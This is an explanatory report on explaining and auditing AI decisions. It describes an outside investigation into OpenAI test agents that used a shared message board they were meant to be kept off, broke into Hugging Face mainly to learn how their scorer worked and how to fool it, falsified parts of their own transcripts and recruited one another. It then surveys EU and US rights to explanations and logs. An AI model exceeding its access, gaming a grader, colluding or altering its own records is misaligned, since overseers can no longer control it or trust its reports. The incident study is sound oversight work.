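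However, an auditor can find only what she thinks of trying. A behaviour that never appears in 300 runs could still affect about 1% of customers, or appear only with a phrase she never uses. If the system can recognise test forms, it may treat her differently, by the same trick that fools explanation methods. A change in the refusal rate also does not show whether the model, a document or a filter caused it, which the bank needs to know to fix the problem.

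Bordt and colleagues note that an examiner with the source code and training data could run powerful tests, but would need a lot of staff and time. They also say it is still an open question how much an examiner can assess by queries alone.

Most of the disagreement disappears once the claim is specific. An auditor can use queries to show that a blank field raises the refusal rate by a stated amount, but needs records to show that a system never considers age or to explain a letter from last month. The auditor usually gets those records by visiting the company under conditions the company sets.

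### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, during a hacking test run by OpenAI, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

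The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, were using a shared message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. They could ask for data and interview OpenAI's researchers, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

OpenAI first gave the outside auditors about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more. It chose these by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face or of the flaws the agents exploited. A keyword search like this finds behavior the searcher already knows about, but it may miss what led up to that behavior.

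The investigators measured how much they were missing by checking their transcripts against a copy of the message board, which OpenAI had also given them. The copy had about 1.2 million entries, many of them fragments of files. They drew 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to a transcript they had. OpenAI repeated this with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

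For the third visit, OpenAI supplied every transcript from the test that showed contact with the message board, which brought the total to about 1,300. This time the investigators matched 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in the set. They concluded that those agents produced well over 95% of the board's activity, although one failure in 100 is compatible with about 5% of all messages having no match in the set. Some transcripts were incomplete, so the set contained a little over 90% of what the agents had done on the board.

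The fuller set changed the investigators' account of the incident as well as the numbers. Messages on the board often mentioned "PHASEONE", which the investigators had taken for a stage in a joint project. On the third visit, they learned that it was the name of an agent that had given hundreds of assignments to others. They also learned only then that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. Cotra told the New York Times, in a report that The Indian Express republished, that the investigators' view of the incident "changed in big ways" over the six days.

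### Records that the agents had altered

At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained falsified steps, in which the transcript shows one command but the agent ran another. The cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, such as a command that should have printed "REAL" but returned "SPOOFTEST". The agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer that they believed would read their transcripts, and the investigators saw little sign of attempts to deceive people.

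Wijk and colleagues looked for subtler falsification and found none, but they point out that a successful forgery might leave no trace. Their search also missed at least one agent they knew had done it, so the true figure is probably higher than 7%. Falsification undermines the usually unstated assumption, when explaining an output, that the system cannot write in its own log. An investigator can check for falsification by comparing the transcript with a record the agent could not reach. The message board served this purpose only partly, because agents had tried to edit messages there too, apparently without success.

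Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had AI analysts read them and based their account largely on the results. They spent roughly $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. The AI analysts overlooked a large part of the data for one chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. Wijk told the New York Times that the AI analysts' work was "very credulous".

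The analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators did not notice the model lying, but they are not confident they would have noticed if it had. They think a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but nobody could have read that much in six days.

### To understand the scorer, or to steal the answers?

The investigation's main conclusion about motive is that the agents attacked Hugging Face primarily to find out how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers to their tasks.

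The best support comes from what the agents already had. Each task required an agent to exploit one specified software flaw and so obtain a secret string, called a flag. By the estimate of the test's creators, about 30% to 40% of the targets were impossible to exploit in that way. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They did not submit it, because they believed that the scorer would check how they had got it and fail them. (They were wrong. OpenAI was not using any such check, so they could have submitted the flags and passed.)

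The agents had little reason to attack anyone just to get the answer. They lacked a way to make the answer look legitimate, and to find one they needed to know what the scorer examined. Before the attack, most message board activity already concerned ways to fool the scorer or tamper with what it would examine.

The investigators also had their AI analysts label the reasons given by the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one reason per agent.

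| Reason found in the transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target of the attack task | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The two motives are hard to separate using these counts, because 97 and 89 are close and most agents had both. When the analysts had to name one primary motive for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The second group is still ambiguous, because an agent might want someone else's transcript to see how the scorer had treated it. The investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully.

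The labels also describe what the agents wrote in their reasoning, as interpreted by analysts that were inclined to believe it. A direct test would replay the moment when an agent decides whether to join the attack. In some replays, the agent would learn exactly how the scorer works, and in others it would receive a legitimate solution to its task. If the conclusion is right, learning how the scorer works should deter more agents than receiving a solution, at least among those that could already produce the flag.

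Nobody outside OpenAI could run that test. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, and it told the investigators that its own researchers could not use the model either. The investigators therefore had to infer causes from the record of a single incident, whereas Anthropic had been able to replay its incidents hundreds of times.

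The conclusion is well supported as an account of what the agents were trying to do, mainly because it explains why they kept going after they had the flags, though the percentages support it less than they seem to.

### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face investigated the attack using evidence that OpenAI did not control. Its technical timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), covers about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. Hugging Face recovered these actions from logs that the attackers had left on an outside server and matched them with its own platform's logs.

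According to SecurityBrief UK, Hugging Face used these events to reconstruct the order of the attack, identify the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. The events also allowed it to report, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), that it had found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. OpenAI's transcripts would be a poor basis for that statement because they record what the agents attempted, while the evidence of what the servers did is in Hugging Face's logs.

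Hugging Face's logs contained the agents' commands but not the reasoning behind them. An agent looking for answers and an agent looking for clues about the scorer might both download the same private dataset, so the log entries would be much the same in either case. The disclosure's description of the attacker as "an autonomous AI agent system" was accurate but incomplete. Someone had to read the message board and the transcripts at OpenAI to learn that hundreds of separate agents had recruited one another, and what they had hoped to find.

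Outsiders affected by a system may also hold records of what it did. The bank's applicant has her letter, and a credit agency might have a record of the assistant's lookup. Neither record explains the refusal on its own, but the bank cannot alter them, and an auditor can check the bank's log against both.

### What OpenAI left out of scope

OpenAI set the dates and agreed with the investigators on seven questions. It could remove any non-public information from their report, and it limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so they had to paraphrase the rest. The investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. Readers have to take their word for this, as they do with a developer's own account, though the investigators have less reason to mislead readers.

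The investigators have some reason to be gentle. METR took no payment, but the report acknowledges in a footnote that METR's work depends on good relations with AI companies. The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and they say this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

In the New York Times report that The Indian Express republished, Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, said that the investigation covered only a small part of what happened, and arguably not the most important part. He meant the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's infrastructure, which was out of scope. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, said that inspectors get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, even though the makers of those systems also have secrets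 to protect. OpenAI replied that it had invited the researchers in and supported publication, and that the collaboration set an important precedent.

Limiting the scope also limited which contrastive questions the investigators could answer. The transcripts can help explain why an agent attacked Hugging Face rather than continuing with its task, but not why this model joined in when another might have refused. That depends on the model's training, and the agreement did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could be why they accepted assignments from strangers on a message board. Testing this would require the training records, or a version of the model trained without the collaboration training.

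## Who has a legal right to an explanation or to the records?

The researchers who visited OpenAI saw only what the company agreed to show them. The law can force a company to disclose more, but how much depends on the country and on whether the information is for the applicant, the bank's regulator or the public. Suppose first that the bank operates in the European Union (EU).

### The customer and the ten-euro phone contract

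Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. It mainly concerns decisions that a company makes solely by automated means and that have legal or similarly serious effects. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Lawyers long disagreed about whether Article 15(1)(h) gave people a right to an explanation, because the word "explanation" appears only in the regulation's preamble.

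The Court of Justice of the European Union answered the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy. The agency told her little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had already complied.

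The agency may also have given CK false information. The score it gave her showed very good credit, but the assessment behind the refusal had found that she could not afford €10 a month. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought CK should receive her data, the formula and the value the agency had given her for each factor. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores the same formula had produced in the six months before and after her own, so that she could check the agency's account, which Le Merrer and Trédan's nightclub guest lacks the evidence to do.

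The Court of Justice held that CK has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result. She must be able to understand which of her data the agency used, and the agency must explain the calculation even if it is complex. Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The explanation must help her contest the decision, which is the main purpose of the right.

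The judgment also deals with two contrastive questions. The Court said that the Austrian judges could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. And if the agency really had produced two conflicting assessments, it has to explain why they differ. (Miller would call that a congruent question, since both outputs are real.)

A false explanation does not meet this standard, because it does not describe what the agency "actually applied". But the Court did not adopt the expert's list, and its ruling gives CK no general right to the material she would need to check the agency's account. If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. The authority or court could also use the information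 to check the explanation. Austria could not keep a law that generally denied access whenever access would compromise a trade secret.

The Court's remark about changed data seems to allow the bank to give its applicant the kind of explanation an edit search produces, but the remark covers only changes to personal data. Her missing income figure would presumably count, but the bank's new policy document would not. The bank could therefore truthfully write that an income figure would probably have changed the reply, and never mention the document. She could answer that the document contains the rule the assistant followed and is therefore part of the "principles actually applied". Her reading seems better, but the Court did not discuss systems that retrieve their rules from a document store.

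### When an officer signs the refusal

If a bank officer reviews and signs each refusal, the bank can argue that the decision is not solely automated. The applicant may then have to rely on Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which covers decisions that an organisation makes on the basis of an AI system's output, even if a person makes the final choice. The applicant can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision (European Commission, *Article 86*).

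The right has several limits:

- It covers only the high-risk uses listed in an annex to the Act. These include assessing people's creditworthiness, but Article 86 leaves out critical infrastructure, which is also on the list.
- The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.
- EU or national law can make exceptions.
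- It applies only where no other EU law already provides the same right.

An article published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, argues that the right in Article 86 may have little practical effect because the GDPR already contains an equivalent and the right covers only high-risk systems. BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for Article 86, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanations must enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively. Article 86 does not mention alternatives. The explanation "The assistant recommended a refusal because your income figure was missing, and our officer agreed" would arguably cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision without telling the applicant why she did not get a referral.

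It is also unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a consumer manual on the Austrian social ministry's website, gave the article's starting date as August 2, 2026. Shortly before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed much of the Act. It did not name Article 86 among the postponed provisions, but it postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, until December 2, 2027 for the uses on the list. It also exempts high-risk systems already on the market by then, unless their design changes significantly afterwards.

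A bank could therefore argue that Article 86 has no high-risk systems to apply to until at least December 2027. An applicant could reply that if legislators had wanted to postpone her right, they would have listed it among the postponed provisions. The bank's argument is hard to dismiss, though, because the exemption for older systems is worded to cover the whole Act except the banned practices.

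### Logs and who can ask for them

Explanations depend on records, which the AI Act covers separately. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The provider must keep the logs it controls for an appropriate period of at least six months, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 19* page. Article 26 places a similar duty on organisations that use the system.

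These duties do not guarantee that anyone could replay the applicant's request. The Act specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. For other high-risk systems, it requires logs that help identify risks and monitor how the system works. A bank could plausibly claim that its log complied even if it left out both the retrieved policy document and the random seed.

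Six months is also short compared with how long a dispute can last. More than five years passed between the Austrian court's decision in CK's favour and the judgment of the Court of Justice, so a company that deleted its logs after six months would have had no logs left to examine.

Only authorities can demand the logs under the AI Act. Article 21 lets a competent authority that gives reasons obtain them from the provider. For a bank's credit system, that authority is normally the financial supervisor. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as those that enforce discrimination law, can obtain documents through the authority that supervises the system. Under the Omnibus, that authority must ask the provider or user for the documents where necessary.

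The applicant and the consumer group can both complain to an authority, but neither can demand the logs. The applicant has a separate GDPR right to a copy of her personal data. That would cover her form and should cover any score the bank had calculated for her, but probably not the policy document.

The duties to create and keep logs will apply to credit assessment and the other listed uses from December 2, 2027, and to high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2, 2028. Public authorities that use older high-risk systems have until August 2, 2030 to comply. Until these duties apply to the bank, its other legal duties and its own policies determine what it keeps.

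### What regulators can ask of a model's developer

The bank rents its model, so the supplier holds some of the evidence. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model for its technical documentation and any other information needed to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. If that is not enough, or if the Commission is investigating serious risks across the EU, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself. It can request access through the kind of interface customers use, or by other technical means, including the source code.

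The Commission could use these powers to learn how the supplier tested a new version of the model. The powers do not require the supplier to explain one customer's output, and the supplier probably could not explain it without the bank's documents and instructions.

In the Omnibus, the European Union gave the Commission's AI Office stronger powers over systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a chatbot run by the developer that trained the model. The AI Office can order the company to provide access and explanations and to keep relevant data. Its inspectors can enter business premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. A company risks a fine if it gives misleading information, and can face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover if it resists an inspection.

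These powers go well beyond what the METR and Redwood researchers had at OpenAI, and they make a false explanation much riskier. But they don't cover the bank's assistant, because the bank and the model's developer are separate companies. The AI Office may use the information it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act, so an applicant could not count on it for evidence in a dispute with her lender.

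### Refused credit in the United States

American law gives a refused borrower a narrower right, which applies whether a person or a machine made the decision. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the rule that implements it, require a lender to give specific principal reasons for refusing credit. Saying that the applicant did not reach the lender's qualifying score is not specific enough. The lender can include the reasons in the refusal notice or tell the applicant that she may request them.

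The official commentary on Regulation B shows how a lender that uses a points system can choose the principal reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for applicants who reached or slightly exceeded the pass mark, and report the factors on which she fell furthest short. It can also use the average for all applicants.

| | Points for income | Points for payment history |
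|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 10 | 15 |
| Average for those who just passed | 22 | 18 |
| Average for all applicants | 20 | 28 |

Compared with applicants who just passed, she is 12 points short on income and 3 on payment history, so income is her main problem. Compared with all applicants, she is 10 points short on income and 13 on payment history, so payment history comes first. The commentary allows either method. The lender's choice of comparison can change the explanation, as with the reference groups that Bordt and colleagues varied, and the lender need not disclose that choice in the notice. The comparison with applicants who just passed is more informative for someone who wants to know why she failed rather than passed.

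The notice also does not have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant. The lender may write "length of residence", for example, without adding that she has not lived at her address long enough. If an applicant leaves a field blank, Regulation B lets the lender, instead of refusing her, send a notice that lists the missing information and sets a deadline for supplying it.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in a circular that lenders must give specific reasons even if they rely on complex algorithms (CFPB, 2022). The law firm Greenberg Traurig (2022) noted that this included models too opaque for the lender itself to identify the reasons accurately. In a second circular, the bureau said that lenders using AI could not tick reasons on its sample form if those reasons did not accurately describe the real ones (CFPB, 2023).

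According to CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*, the bureau withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025. The withdrawal did not repeal the Act or Regulation B, and the bureau had presented the first circular as a reminder of existing duties, so lenders still have to give specific principal reasons. But the withdrawal removed the bureau's official view that opacity is no excuse, and a lender that wants to test that point may now find it easier.

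### State laws on incidents and audits

Some states have passed laws about the developers of the most capable models. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires them to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The report includes the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical incident, a short plain description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. Illinois's SB 315 is another of the recent state laws on incident reports and independent audits.

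With a 15-day deadline, officials get a warning quickly, but the developer has little time to find the cause. Anthropic gave one account of its models' attacks in July 2026 and withdrew it in September, after many replays. A report written in the first 15 days might have contained the wrong explanation. SB 53 requires a description of the event rather than its cause, so the developer can file an accurate report without knowing why the model attacked rather than stood down.

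Independent audits could help people explain an output later if the auditors check whether the developer keeps complete logs and can replay an incident. An audit of general safety procedures would not explain any particular output.

### What each audience gets

| Audience | What the law gives them | Form | Does it answer "why this rather than that?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person subject to an automated decision, EU | The procedure and principles applied to her data | A concise explanation, on request | Sometimes, if it describes how different data would have changed the result |
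| Person affected by a high-risk system, EU | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | An explanation from the organisation that used it | Only if that organisation chooses to |
| EU and national regulators | Logs, documentation and sometimes access to the model | Records and tests | Not directly, but they may be able to find out |
| Refused borrower, US | The principal reasons | A written notice | Partly, because the comparison can stay hidden |
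| California's emergency office | The facts of a critical incident | A short report | No |

### Do these duties ask too little?

These laws cover few AI outputs. A customer refused a refund by a chatbot, or a programmer whose coding assistant deleted a file, would probably have no right to an explanation under any of them. A refused borrower does get an explanation, but the lender partly chooses which question to answer. None of the laws requires the lender to ask what reply she had expected, so it can explain why it did not approve her when she wanted to know why it did not refer her.

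She also has few ways to check the answer. CK had to go through an authority and several courts, even though she had a score that contradicted the refusal. Most people receive a plausible reason and have nothing to compare it to. Regulators could check it for them, but in the EU the main logging duties have not started, and the exemption for older systems may leave many of those systems outside the duties for years.

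The opposite complaint is that the law demands explanations nobody can give. No one can state the "procedure and principles" by which billions of weights produced one reply, let alone do so both concisely and completely. There may also be no principal reason, since in the bank's two-by-two experiment either the document or the blank field could be called the main cause, depending on which was changed first. When the reply is partly random, the bank may be unable to say whether different data "would have led to a different result".

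This complaint is right about the mechanism, but the Court of Justice did not ask for an account of the mechanism. It expressly rejected a description of every step and suggested an alternative that the bank can test. With the new document, providing an income figure lowers the chance of a refusal from 73% to 27%. Therefore, at least 46 of every 73 refused customers, or 63%, would not have been refused if they had provided a figure, however the random draws fell. The bank can truthfully tell the applicant that an income figure would probably have changed the result, even if it never saved the seed. It can also list both the blank field and the document as reasons without saying how much each contributed to the refusal.

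The bank cannot test a document it no longer has on a model its supplier has replaced. It then cannot fulfil a duty to explain, but mainly because nobody kept the necessary records. Asking for better records would therefore answer much of both complaints. For a credit system, that would mean keeping the retrieved documents, versions, settings and seed for as long as a customer can bring a claim, which is more than the AI Act will clearly require even after December 2027. It would also mean storing more personal data for longer, but the GDPR requires companies to keep such data no longer than they need it.
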